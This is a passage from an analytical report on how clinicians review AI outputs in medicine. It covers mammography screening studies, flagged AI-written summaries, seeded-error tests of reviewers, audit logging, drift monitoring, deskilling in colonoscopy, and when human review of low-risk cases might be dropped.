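Overall, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the comparison group, with almost the same recall rate. These figures are adjusted because the study was not randomized. Radiologists chose which software to use for each examination, and they could already see in the worklist which mammograms the AI had tagged as normal. Some read those in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving the most weight to examinations that could easily have ended up in either group. The correction held up in several checks, but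 a randomized trial would be more convincing.

### Reading times and the normal tag

Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations with an alert score, 30 seconds on those without any AI label and 16 seconds on those tagged normal. The long times for alert cases suggest that radiologists didn't usually dismiss the alerts without looking. But the times are grouped by the AI's prediction, not by the radiologist's response, so the median could be long even if radiologists rejected some alerts quickly. Suspicious mammograms also take longer to read, with or without an alert.

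The short reading times for examinations tagged normal deserve more attention than they have had. The AI tagged 154,891 examinations in the AI group as normal. Radiologists or their colleagues sent 8,032 of these to a consensus conference anyway, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancers. In the comparison group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the AI had classed as normal. The rate was 1.3 cancers per 10,000 of these examinations in the AI group and 2.3 in the comparison group.

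The tag may have made radiologists less watchful, or the difference could come from how they chose which examinations to read in which viewer. The sample of 45 cancers is too small to settle the question. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag "may exploit automation bias" in a useful way, by discouraging needless recalls. If so, it could also discourage some necessary ones.

The researchers also simulated a program in which nobody reads the normal-tagged mammograms:

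| Compared with screening without AI | Radiologists read everything | Nobody reads normal-tagged mammograms |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 17.6% more | 16.7% more |
| Women recalled | 2.5% fewer | 15.0% fewer |
| Consensus conferences | 1.4% more | 19.4% fewer |
| Reading workload | Unchanged | 56.7% lower |

Human review of the normal-tagged mammograms seems inefficient on these figures, with 95 recalls for each cancer found, but more careful reading might have found more cancers. The simulation counts only those that radiologists found after seeing the tag and spending a median of 16 seconds on the mammogram. It also leaves out cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed, because the researchers waited only 200 days for results, too short for most interval cancers to appear.

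### The 1,156 rejected alerts

Radiologists rejected 1,156 of the alerts they saw. Eisemann and colleagues say they don't know whether these rejections were correct and planned to check after two to three years. The last women in the study had their mammograms in February 2023, so most should have had another by now, but no follow-up of the rejected alerts seems to have been published.

The answer could change the verdict on the radiologists considerably. If follow-up finds 20 cancers among the rejected alerts, the radiologists will have accepted 204 of 224 correct alerts, or 91%. If it finds 200, they will have accepted only about half. (Both figures ignore any cancers among the 536 women whose alerts the radiologists accepted but who were not recalled.)

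At least a few of the rejected alerts probably concerned real cancers. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* applied different software to old Norwegian mammograms and found that 8.1% of interval cancers were in women whose previous screening had an AI score in the top 1%. But the Norwegian readers had cleared those women without seeing the scores, and German radiologists who saw an alert might have recalled some of them.

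Follow-up could also show how many of the accepted alerts led to overdiagnosis, which is finding a cancer that would never have harmed the woman. Of the 204 cancers found through alerts, 61 (30%) were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to a milk duct. Only some of these would have become dangerous. Women with rejected alerts had similar scores but no immediate treatment, so their later diagnoses would help to show how many. They would be an imperfect comparison group, because radiologists presumably rejected the alerts that looked least worrying.

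Other live studies also lack outcomes for dismissed flags. In the German study by Lehnen and colleagues, the consensus conference dismissed about 712 of the 861 mammograms that only the AI had sent to it, and the follow-up was too short to show whether any of those women had cancer. The Aberdeen readers dismissed flags for another 1,290 women. In total, these three studies have more than 3,000 dismissed flags whose outcomes are still unknown.

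### The London arbitrations

Warren and colleagues avoided the wait by using old mammograms, mostly from 2016, from women whose later health was already known. They counted a woman as having cancer if she was diagnosed within 39 months of the mammogram. After exclusions, 45,602 women remained, 723 of them with cancer.

The researchers compared a human arm, which used the decisions of the two people who originally read the mammogram, with an AI arm, in which Google's software replaced the second person. The 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases in batches of ten that mixed both arms.

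Each pair first looked at the current mammogram and any from the previous screening round. They then saw the earlier human opinions on paper and, in the AI arm, boxes around the areas that the software had marked as suspicious. The boxes had no scores, so the pair couldn't tell a strong suspicion from a weak one. Only one reader had used AI before, but all had watched a ten-minute video about the software and studied 100 examples of its decisions with the correct answers.

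The counts below of women with cancer are calculated from the published percentages. "Flagged" means at least one of the two original readings recommended recall.

| | Human arm: flagged | Human arm: recalled after arbitration | AI arm: flagged | AI arm: recalled after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at the original screening (352 women) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval cancer (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
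| Cancer found at the next round (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| All cancers (723) | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |
| Sensitivity | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Sensitivity is low in both arms because the total includes cancers that surfaced up to three years later, many of which nobody could have seen at the time.

Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 70 more women with cancer than the human arm. After arbitration, the difference was nine, which could be due to chance. The AI arm did no worse than the human arm and took much less reading time, which was the main thing the study tested.

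Most of the AI arm's loss of sensitivity came from the 93 correct AI recalls that the arbitrators overruled, 80 of them for interval or next-round cancers. The details of the study support a milder judgment of the 22 experienced readers than these numbers alone would.

### Did the arbitrators fail?

The arbitrators were usually right to dismiss the AI's recalls. Of the 3,124 women without cancer whom the AI had recalled and who went to arbitration, they cleared 2,307. They also mistakenly cleared 93 women with cancer, so 96% of their 2,400 dismissals were correct. Accepting every AI recall would have avoided those 93 mistakes, but the program would have had to call back another 2,307 women without cancer, or about 25 for each cancer.

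Still, about 3.9% of the 2,400 women whose recalls the arbitrators dismissed had cancer within 39 months, compared with 1.6% of all the women in the study. The AI's marks therefore contained some information that the arbitrators didn't use.

Part of the AI's apparent success was due to chance. The software drew at least one box on 7% of the mammograms of women without cancer. At that rate, it would have marked the mammograms of about 26 of the 371 women with interval or next-round cancers even if it had detected none of their cancers, compared with the roughly 105 it did mark. When Warren and colleagues counted only boxes in the right place, the AI's sensitivity fell from 27% to 16% for interval cancers and from 29% to 15% for next-round cancers.

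The same problem affects the dismissed cases. The AI marked the wrong place in 36 women and only the cancer in 24. In another 20, it marked the cancer but also healthy tissue, and in four women with more than one cancer, it marked one and missed another. The strongest evidence of poor review therefore comes from the 24 women in whom the AI marked only the cancer, not from all 93. Recalling a woman for the wrong spot might still have led to a diagnosis, though, because further tests can show more of the breast.

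Other programs besides Google's also misplace marks. In the study of 46 interval cancers after three-dimensional mammograms, the AI had marked the right place in 16 and the wrong place in 11. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips. Among 10 with interval cancers and a raised AI score, the AI had marked a different part of the breast in seven. These are small studies of different programs, but they all suggest that researchers overstate early detection if they check only whether the AI recalled the right woman.

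Earlier mammograms also influenced the arbitrators. About 75% of the 93 women had one available, compared with about half of all women sent to arbitration in the AI arm. The arbitrators said the earlier images had changed their decision for 65.7% of the women who had them, or roughly 46 women. (The paper's discussion section gives the share as 71%.) The AI did not use earlier images. Tissue that looks the same as it did three years ago is probably harmless, but some cancers grow slowly enough to look unchanged, and in those cases the comparison may have given false reassurance.

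This explanation is limited because, across all the AI-arm cases with earlier mammograms, arbitrators said the images had changed their decision 60.0% of the time, not much less often than in the mistaken dismissals.

Arbitration also discarded cancers in the human arm, which is the best check on the idea that the readers were simply prejudiced against AI. Excluding cancers found at the original screening, the arbitrators recalled 21 of the 51 women whom human readers had flagged (41%) and 31 of the 124 flagged in the AI arm (25%). They rejected a larger share of flags in the AI arm, but they rejected most of the human ones too. These are difficult cases, and 93% of all arbitrations involved women without cancer.

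The arbitrators even dismissed 26 cancers in the human arm that the original service had found. Readers disagree about some mammograms, and the study may have added to this because, for some women, the copied paperwork gave the earlier reader's opinion without showing where the suspicious area was. Leaving these women out did not change the main results.

Some distrust of the AI probably remains. The arbitrators were dissatisfied with its assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all the AI-arm arbitrations. At the end of the study, 15 of the 21 readers who answered a survey said they "somewhat trusted" the software, the second-lowest of five options. More than half said it was unreliable because it marked too many calcium deposits, and the same number said it was unreliable when earlier mammograms existed. Those complaints were reasonable, but a reader who has dismissed dozens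 of poor marks may find it harder to take the next one seriously. The AI had drawn an average of 1.27 misplaced boxes on the 93 mammograms, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer.

Arbitrators in the two arms also recalled similar shares of women, 4.2% in the human arm and 3.9% in the AI arm, although the AI arm had far more flags. Perhaps experienced readers have a fixed threshold for how suspicious a mammogram must look before they recall someone, and extra flags don't change it much. If so, a more sensitive AI would mostly produce more dismissed flags unless its marks also gave readers better reasons to recall someone. Warren and colleagues suggest showing the type of abnormality and a confidence value for each box, having the AI use earlier mammograms, and telling readers afterwards which of its predictions were correct. They didn't test any of these changes.

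The study was also artificial, which could have biased its results in either direction. The readers worked outside normal hours and knew that no woman's care depended on their decisions. PRAIM's radiologists made real decisions, but nobody has yet published what happened to the women whose alerts they rejected.

### Flags on AI-written summaries

Language models now summarize patients' records and conversations with doctors, and reviewers have to check the summaries for important facts that were left out and statements that the source doesn't support. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that flags both. One model writes the summary. Another assesses how important each source sentence is, whether the summary covers it, and whether the source supports each summary sentence. Software puts blue flags on source sentences that seem important but missing from the summary,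 and red flags on summary sentences that seem unsupported.

In one example, a doctor tells a man with heart failure that the nurse will come in and see him soon. The summary of the conversation says that the nurse will review his medications and explain how to take them, which nobody had said. The system flagged that sentence and one other unsupported sentence, along with four that a reference model classified as correct. A reviewer would have to check six of the 33 sentences instead of all of them.

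The thresholds come from a method related to the conformal one described earlier. Developers can choose, for example, to leave no more than 15% of omissions unflagged on average. Meeting that target can require many flags. For long discharge records, the system flagged about 236 source sentences per document, or two-thirds of the record, so the flags did little to direct anyone's attention.

Three clinicians tested the system in a randomized study. Each reviewed 25 documents, marking important sentences missing from the summary and then correcting the summary. They saw the flags in 37 of the 75 reviews. GPT-5 had produced the reference list of omissions.

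| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions that the clinician marked or a flag showed | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Omissions that the clinician marked | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Unsupported sentences that the clinician removed or rewrote | 47% | 56% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The rise from 50% to 79% overstates the clinicians' improvement because it counts every omission that a flag displayed, even if the clinician ignored it. Flags that nobody read would have scored 56.7% on this measure. The clinicians' own detection rose by about ten points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and one of the three clinicians improved only from 70% to 71%.

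When clinicians had the flags, they removed or rewrote 51% of the unsupported sentences with a flag and 58% of those without one. If the flags had guided their corrections, they should have corrected a larger share of the flagged sentences. The overall increase in corrections from 47% to 56% must therefore have another explanation, such as chance or the particular documents in each group. One clinician reported rewriting most summaries from scratch, which would make individual flags largely irrelevant.

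Bedi and colleagues also had GPT-5 check 70 of the corrected summaries. Editing reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points whether or not the clinician saw flags. On this evidence, the flags showed clinicians more omissions but did not lead to more complete summaries.

The study has other limitations. All three clinicians were co-authors. The study used an earlier version of the system, so its results don't show how clinicians would respond to the current flags. The reference list is also questionable, because it included only about 15% of the sentences the clinicians marked as missing. Either the clinicians marked far too many sentences or GPT-5 used a narrower standard for important omissions than they did. Bedi and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations and call the study preliminary.

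For flags on predictions such as sepsis scores, a study would need to follow the patients whose alerts a nurse dismissed and count how many developed sepsis. The San Diego team's chart review could show whether false alarms had been reasonable, but not how many dismissed alerts had been correct. Treatment would also complicate a follow-up study. If a nurse accepts an alert and the patient promptly gets antibiotics, an infection may never develop into sepsis, and a correct alert can then look false. A biopsy after a mammogram shows much more clearly whether a flag was correct.

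### What a study must record

To show that clinicians reviewed flags well, a study needs most of the following.

1. **The reviewer's judgment before the flag appeared.** This shows whether the flag changed the reviewer's mind. PRAIM has it because the alert came only after the radiologist had cleared the mammogram.
2. **Every flag and the response to it.** The record should include flags that the software raised but never displayed, and it should say whether the reviewer accepted, changed or dismissed each one. Bedi and colleagues did not log whether clinicians accepted or rejected individual flags, so they had to infer the effect from the edits.
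3. **The reason and the time taken for each response.** Reasons help to separate a careful dismissal from a careless one, as the London arbitrators' answers about earlier mammograms did. Times are more useful if researchers report them separately for accepted and dismissed flags.
4. **What later reviewers did.** In PRAIM, about half of the accepted alerts did not lead to a recall. If some of those women had cancer, the radiologist who accepted the alert was right and the mistake came later.
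5. **The outcome for dismissed flags as well as accepted ones.** Accepted flags usually lead to tests, so their outcomes are known within weeks, while a dismissed flag may take years to prove wrong. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a Norwegian study, sets a good standard. It included high-scoring mammograms as cancer-free only if the woman had two more clear screening rounds, with up to six years of follow-up.
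6. **Whether the flag pointed to the right thing.** For a mammogram this means the location of the cancer, and for a summary the particular sentence. A sepsis alert that fires because of a mistyped lactate is hardly a success if the patient happens to have an infection.
7. **Comparable cases without the flag.** The London human arm showed that arbitrators also discard many correct human flags, and the unflagged sentences in the CARE study showed that clinicians corrected errors just as often without a flag. Either study would have been easy to misread without that comparison.

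With these records, researchers can calculate the share of false flags that reviewers dismissed and the share of correct flags that they dismissed. In London, the arbitrators dismissed 74% of the AI's false recalls that reached them. For correct recalls, researchers should report the share dismissed separately for marks in the right place and marks in the wrong place, because a reviewer has a fair chance to agree only when the mark is in the right place.

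None of the three studies meets the whole list:

| | PRAIM | London arbitrations | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment before the flag | Yes | No | No |
| Response to each flag | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outcome of dismissed flags | Not yet published | Yes, over 39 months | Only against GPT-5's list |
| Accuracy of the flag's location | Not reported | Yes, for most cancers | Yes, by sentence |
| Comparison without the flag | Yes, but not randomized | Yes | Yes, randomized |
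| Real patient care | Yes | No | No |

PRAIM could fill its most important gap without recruiting anyone else by linking the 1,156 rejected alerts to the women's next mammograms and to cancer registries. It could do the same for the 3,140 examinations in the comparison group that scored above the alert threshold but that radiologists read without seeing an alert. If cancers later appeared much less often after the rejected alerts than after the comparison examinations that radiologists had cleared, the radiologists probably rejected the right alerts.

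## Testing the reviewers and monitoring the process after launch

A hospital that has just launched an AI system can test its reviewers by giving them outputs it already knows to be wrong, mixed with correct ones, and recording which ones they change. This gives an early measure of how well the reviewers work, whereas missed cancers can take years to come to light. After that, the hospital needs logs and regular audits, because the model, the patients and the reviewers can all change.

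Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, recommends that any executive who reports human oversight as a safeguard test it by seeding known errors. His test measures only how often reviewers catch those errors. A reviewer who rejected every output would get a perfect score, so the test also has to count how many correct outputs reviewers wrongly reject or change.

### A worked test

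Suppose ten radiologists share the review of an AI that is wrong 5% of the time. The hospital picks 430 past cases with known outcomes, 30 that the AI got wrong and 400 that it got right. Each radiologist reviews 43 of them, including three AI errors, on the usual screen and at the usual pace. The hospital keeps the share of errors in the test (7%) close to the real rate because people may judge cases differently when the mix changes, as the galaxy experiment suggested.

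| AI output | Cases | Changed by reviewers | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 30 | 24, all corrected | Catch rate 80% | 61% to 92% |
| Correct | 400 | 8 | Wrong-overturn rate 2% | 0.9% to 3.9% |

With these rates, review would cut the AI's error rate from 5% to 2.9%. But if both true rates were at the bad end of their intervals, review would raise it to 5.7%. Both are unlikely to be that far off at once, but the hospital should be cautious about relying on an 80% catch rate measured on only 30 errors.

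A test needs about 60 errors to narrow the interval for the catch rate to about 10 percentage points either way, and about 250 to narrow it to 5. A hospital that repeats the test to see whether its reviewers are getting worse needs about 80 errors each time to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%.

The test needs many more correct outputs than wrong ones because review helps only if the wrong-overturn rate is very low. At a catch rate of 80%, review of this AI breaks even at a wrong-overturn rate of 4.2%. If the hospital had used only 100 correct outputs and the radiologists had changed two, the interval for the wrong-overturn rate would run from 0.2% to 7%. That range includes the break-even rate, so the hospital couldn't tell whether the reviewers were helping.

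These calculations treat every decision as independent, which is slightly optimistic. Having all ten radiologists read the same 30 errors would produce 300 decisions but less than ten times the information, because if one radiologist misses an error, others probably will too. The test also can't rank individual radiologists, because one who catches two errors out of three could have a true catch rate anywhere from 9% to 99%.

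### Seeding errors without risk to patients

The safest way to test reviewers is with a test set kept separate from live care. In PERFORMS, a long-running scheme in British breast screening, readers judge sets of difficult mammograms with known outcomes and then see how they did. A hospital could do the same and show the AI's output beside each image. However, reviewers who know they are being tested may concentrate harder than they do in routine work.

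Hiding test cases in the live worklist avoids this problem but needs more safeguards. The hospital should use old cases under a test identity and never alter the AI's output for a real patient. The software should reveal the test as soon as the reviewer submits a decision and block any resulting order or letter. Staff should know that tests happen, but not when. Test cases shouldn't delay urgent scans.

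Adding made-up test cases to the normal workload works for images but not for sepsis alerts, because a nurse would notice that the patient doesn't exist. For alerts, the hospital can test reviewers on real past charts in a training copy of the record system.

The errors used to test reviewers should preferably be ones the AI made, since invented errors may be easier or harder to spot. A hospital can collect them during the silent run before launch, a step that *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of AI in joint replacement, also recommends. They should include both cases the AI wrongly cleared and false alarms, and the hospital should report the two separately.

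Using the results of seeded-error tests in staff appraisals would be a mistake, because reviewers who fear missing a seeded error can protect themselves by overturning more outputs, including correct ones.

Published results give managers good reason to run such a test. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, describes a study of junior clinicians who checked medical information written by GPT-4o in simulated consultations. The clinicians detected only 15.8% of its fabrications and did no better when the stakes were higher, and 13% of them found none. More senior clinicians might do better, but a hospital would need to test them to find out.

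### What reviewers missed in discharge summaries

A single catch rate can hide a serious weakness, as a trial in a children's emergency department shows. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes the trial, which researchers posted as a preprint in October 2026. They randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents either assembled from a standard template or drafted by a language model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of whom had AI drafts that a doctor checked before signing.

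| Type of error in the AI drafts | Errors | Corrected by doctors | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements with no support in the record | 22 | 18 | 82% | 60% to 95% |
| Abbreviations expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 | 27% | 11% to 50% |

The combined catch rate would be 55%, which isn't accurate for either kind of error. The trial doesn't show why the rates differ so much. An invented statement may stand out to a doctor who has just seen the child, while a wrong expansion is still a real medical term in a plausible place. A seeded-error test should therefore include enough errors of each important type to calculate separate rates.

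Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts but left 16 of the 22 wrong expansions in place, so a manager who looked only at the number of edited drafts would probably overestimate how carefully they were checking. Yesil recommends comparing the AI's original draft with the signed version and looking for errors in both. This requires the hospital to keep the original, which some systems may overwrite.

The harm seems to have been small. The researchers rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records as seriously consequential, and families understood their instructions about equally well in both groups. But the study covered only one department, and 58 AI drafts are too few to rule out rare serious errors.

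### What to log in live use

Test results go out of date, so the hospital also needs a record of ordinary reviews. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* sensibly recommends keeping enough to reconstruct what happened in a case without burdening clinicians with defensive paperwork. Software can collect most of this record automatically.

| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Software version, inputs, score and the display the reviewer saw | Reconstructing the case |
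| Times of arrival, opening and decision | Finding delays and very quick decisions |
| Reviewer's first judgment, if given before the AI's answer | Separating agreement from deference |
| Response (accepted, changed, dismissed or none) and a reason from a short list | Comparing reviewers, and finding faults that recur |
| Later diagnosis or other outcome | Calculating the catch rate and wrong-overturn rate |
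| Label for test and audit cases | Keeping them out of the ordinary statistics |

Few published studies report even simple measures of human review, such as how often clinicians override alerts. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* reviewed 50 studies, and only four gave the share of alerts overridden, which ranged from 12% to 38%. Those figures don't measure whether the overrides were right.

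A second clinician should recheck a random sample of both dismissed flags and unflagged cases, because their outcomes may arrive late or not at all. If a system produces 10,000 outputs in a month and flags 500, and the reviewers dismiss 400 of the flags, the second clinician would recheck a sample of the 400 dismissed flags and a sample of the 9,500 unflagged outputs.

| Group | Cases | Rechecked | Errors found | Estimated errors in the whole group (95% interval) |
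|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed flags | 400 | 100 | 5 | 20 (7 to 45) |
| Unflagged cases | 9,500 | 200 | 1 | 48 (1 to 260) |

In this example, a case with a dismissed flag is ten times as likely to contain an error as an unflagged case, but there are so many unflagged cases that they may well contain more errors in total. A hospital that audited only dismissed flags would miss those errors. The estimate for unflagged cases is very rough, but it improves as the monthly samples add up. The second clinician shouldn't see the first decision, and the sample should include some accepted flags so that a case's inclusion doesn't reveal that decision.

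### How failures appear in the logs

Most warning signs have an innocent explanation as well, so each needs a follow-up check.

| Failure | Typical pattern | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber-stamping | Nearly every output accepted, in about the same short time for easy and hard cases | The AI is nearly always right | Seeded errors |
| Reflex dismissal | Nearly every flag dismissed within seconds, with the same reason | Nearly every flag is false | Second look at dismissed flags |
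| Drifting model | Flags, missing inputs or overrides change for many reviewers at once | The patients have changed | Compare scores with recent outcomes |
| Growing queue | Longer waits, more unanswered flags, and less time per case late in the shift | A holiday week or a short staff shortage | Compare decisions by hour and by queue length |

Acceptance rates are especially easy to misread. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a perfect reviewer accepts about 95 of every 100 outputs, and one who never looks accepts all 100. Review times can mislead too. A chart may stay open for ten minutes because a nurse is reading it carefully or because the nurse was called away.

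A backlog of flagged cases can cause the other failures. If flags arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, they must let cases wait or spend less time on each. A manager who tracks only waiting times might see them fall and think the problem is solved, when reviewers have started clicking through cases without checking them properly.

### Why individual clinicians rarely notice drift

A model's performance can get worse even if the model itself hasn't changed. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* says this can result from changes in patients, clinical practice, equipment, coding systems and the data that other software supplies. The COVID-19 pandemic brought several of these changes at once, and *From Algorithm to Bedside* notes that models built before the pandemic performed unpredictably once it began.

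The San Diego sepsis system shows why a nurse would struggle to notice a model getting worse. It produces 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse, and about one in five is correct, so each nurse sees about one correct alert every three months. If only one in ten were correct, each nurse would see one about every six months, and nobody could distinguish that change from luck. Across the hospital, correct alerts would fall from about 47 a month to 23 or 24, a much larger drop than chance would normally produce. In the heart-sound experiment, few participants noticed even when the AI went from mostly right to always wrong.

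The hospital has to do this counting, because it holds the outcomes and knows about local changes, such as a new laboratory analyzer. The maker knows when it changed the software and can compare hospitals. If false alarms rise everywhere after an update, the update is the likely cause, but if they rise at only one hospital, the maker should suspect that hospital's data. Each needs the other's information, so a hospital should settle in the purchase contract what they will share and how often.

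The number of flags is the simplest early signal because it can be counted before outcomes are known. In the earlier example, a screening service sees 1,000 women a week and has a flag rate of 9%. If that rate holds, the weekly count will nearly always fall between 63 and 117. A new scanner that doubled the flags would be obvious in the first week. A slow rise to 100 flags a week would stay within those limits, but 13 weeks at that level would produce 1,300 flags instead of 1,170, well outside normal variation. The service therefore needs both weekly and quarterly limits.

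A model can flag a steady number of people and still flag the wrong ones, so the hospital also has to compare its scores with outcomes. The results of that comparison fluctuate even when the long-run average is acceptable. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* describes a COVID-19 model whose AUC was about 0.70 over 19 weeks but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 in different parts of that period. A hospital that withdrew any model whose AUC fell below 0.68 would have withdrawn this one, perhaps only because of noise.

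The arthroplasty review recommends agreeing in advance on what would lead the hospital to retrain, restrict or withdraw a tool. This is good advice, but researchers haven't yet worked out which numbers to use. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of other reviews, leaves open which measures should trigger action and how to check calibration when outcome data arrive late or are scarce.

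Many hospitals don't monitor their AI after launch. The same framework paper cites a national sample in which 58.1% of American hospitals monitored theirs in 2024, most of them without continuous checks for drift. In *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, Yesil (2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all of the studies involved clinicians before launch, but none reported a formal way for them to continue overseeing the system afterwards. Yesil doesn't name the review, and a hospital may have arrangements that a published study leaves out, so the national sample is better evidence of what hospitals do.

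### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Reviewers who always work with AI may get worse at judging without it, which would make them less able to catch its errors. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark possible growths on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 endoscopists, with almost 28 years of experience on average, at four Polish centers (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The centers introduced AI at the end of 2021, and colonoscopies were then done with or without it depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the launch with those done without AI in the three months after. The endoscopists found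 at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

In an interview with GI & Hepatology News, Budzyń and Romańczyk said that the drop appeared in several centers and among most of the endoscopists, so one careless doctor is unlikely to explain it. But the study compared two periods without randomization, so the season, a general trend or a different mix of patients could explain the result, as Sánchez objects. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after statistical adjustment for age and sex, although the adjustment split age only into under 60 and 60 or over. The reason for the colonoscopy was also unknown for more than a third of the patients.

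The finding also depends partly on the measure. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per colonoscopy hardly changed. The total number of adenomas fell, but the drop could be due to chance.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

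| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced group while they were using it. Their results after it was removed, adjusted for differences between patients, were about the same as at the start. They were still gaining experience, which could have hidden some loss of skill, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

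The experienced Norwegian group is the better comparison with the Polish study. Its odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after AI was introduced than before, with an interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. In the Polish study, the odds were 31% lower, with an interval from 11% to 47% lower. The Norwegian result suggests that a loss as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely to be general, but both studies are compatible with a smaller loss.

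The studies also differed in ways that might matter. The Norwegian count left out the smallest growths, which are the easiest to miss. Endoscopists in Norway lost access to the AI entirely, while those in Poland had it on some days and not others. Perhaps the Polish endoscopists searched less hard on days without it. Three months seems a short time for someone with decades of practice to lose a skill, but it is long enough to form a habit of searching less hard. The result for the patient is the same either way, though a habit should be easier to reverse.

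Even a modest drop in detection without AI would matter where AI is available only part of the time. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 points. If a center used AI for half its colonoscopies and lost six points on the rest, its overall gain would be about one point.

### Keeping reviewers able to judge alone

Hospitals have begun to add safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgment, according to *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026). Regular work without AI is an obvious safeguard, but it may not be enough. In the Polish study, nearly half of the colonoscopies counted after the launch were done without AI, and detection on them still fell. For unaided work to be useful, clinicians may need feedback on what they missed.

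Having reviewers judge first would give them practice on every case. Nobody has shown yet that this protects against loss of skill, but Budzyń and colleagues suggest studying it.

A hospital can check whether reviewers are deferring more to the AI or losing skill by including some cases with no AI output in its regular test. If reviewers' scores on those cases hold steady but their catch rate for AI errors falls, they are probably deferring more. If both fall, they may be losing skill, and more practice or training makes sense. The hospital should take the first unaided measurement before launch, since it can't reconstruct one later.

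Clinicians can't detect a decline in their own unaided performance from their daily work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in adenoma detection rate from 28% to 22%, an endoscopist would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies before the change and another 800 after it.

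## Deciding where case-by-case review can be dropped

If a hospital finds from tests and logs that reviewers introduce more errors than they correct, it can redesign the review or stop it. Stopping is now a practical option because some AI systems outperform the clinicians who would check them. A Spanish trial has tested leaving most mammograms to software, and Utah plans to let an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one.

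### The accuracy argument

The case for dropping review follows from the error-rate formula. As an AI becomes more accurate, a reviewer can change a smaller share of its correct outputs before review does harm.

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* comparing its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard published cases, the AI was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. A physician who replaced the AI's answer whenever the two differed would cut its accuracy on the emergency cases from 80% to 47%. To improve on the AI, the physician would have to overrule it selectively. The study can't show how well physicians would do that, because it tested them and the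 AI separately.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The experiments predate today's models, but later medical studies mostly fit the pattern. Physicians using GPT-4 scored well below GPT-4 alone in the trial by Goh and colleagues, while radiologists improved on the much weaker mammogram AI that Sossavi and colleagues tested.

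This argument doesn't justify dropping all review, because an AI that is better overall can still be worse on a recognizable group of cases. Sun and colleagues' referral model, for example, beat the AI alone by sending selected chest X-ray findings to radiologists. The London arbitrators overruled far more of the AI's false recalls than its correct ones, and a program that stopped reviewing the AI's recalls would lose that benefit. Dropping review is easier to justify for mammograms that the AI rates as low risk, where errors are rarest.

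### Leaving low-risk mammograms unread

Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested this in Córdoba, Spain, on 31,301 women aged 50 to 71 screened between March 2022 and January 2024. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes the study in detail. Two radiologists read every examination without AI, as usual. In parallel, software called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. It classed those scoring 1 to 7 as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help.

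| | Standard reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that radiologists read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Total readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

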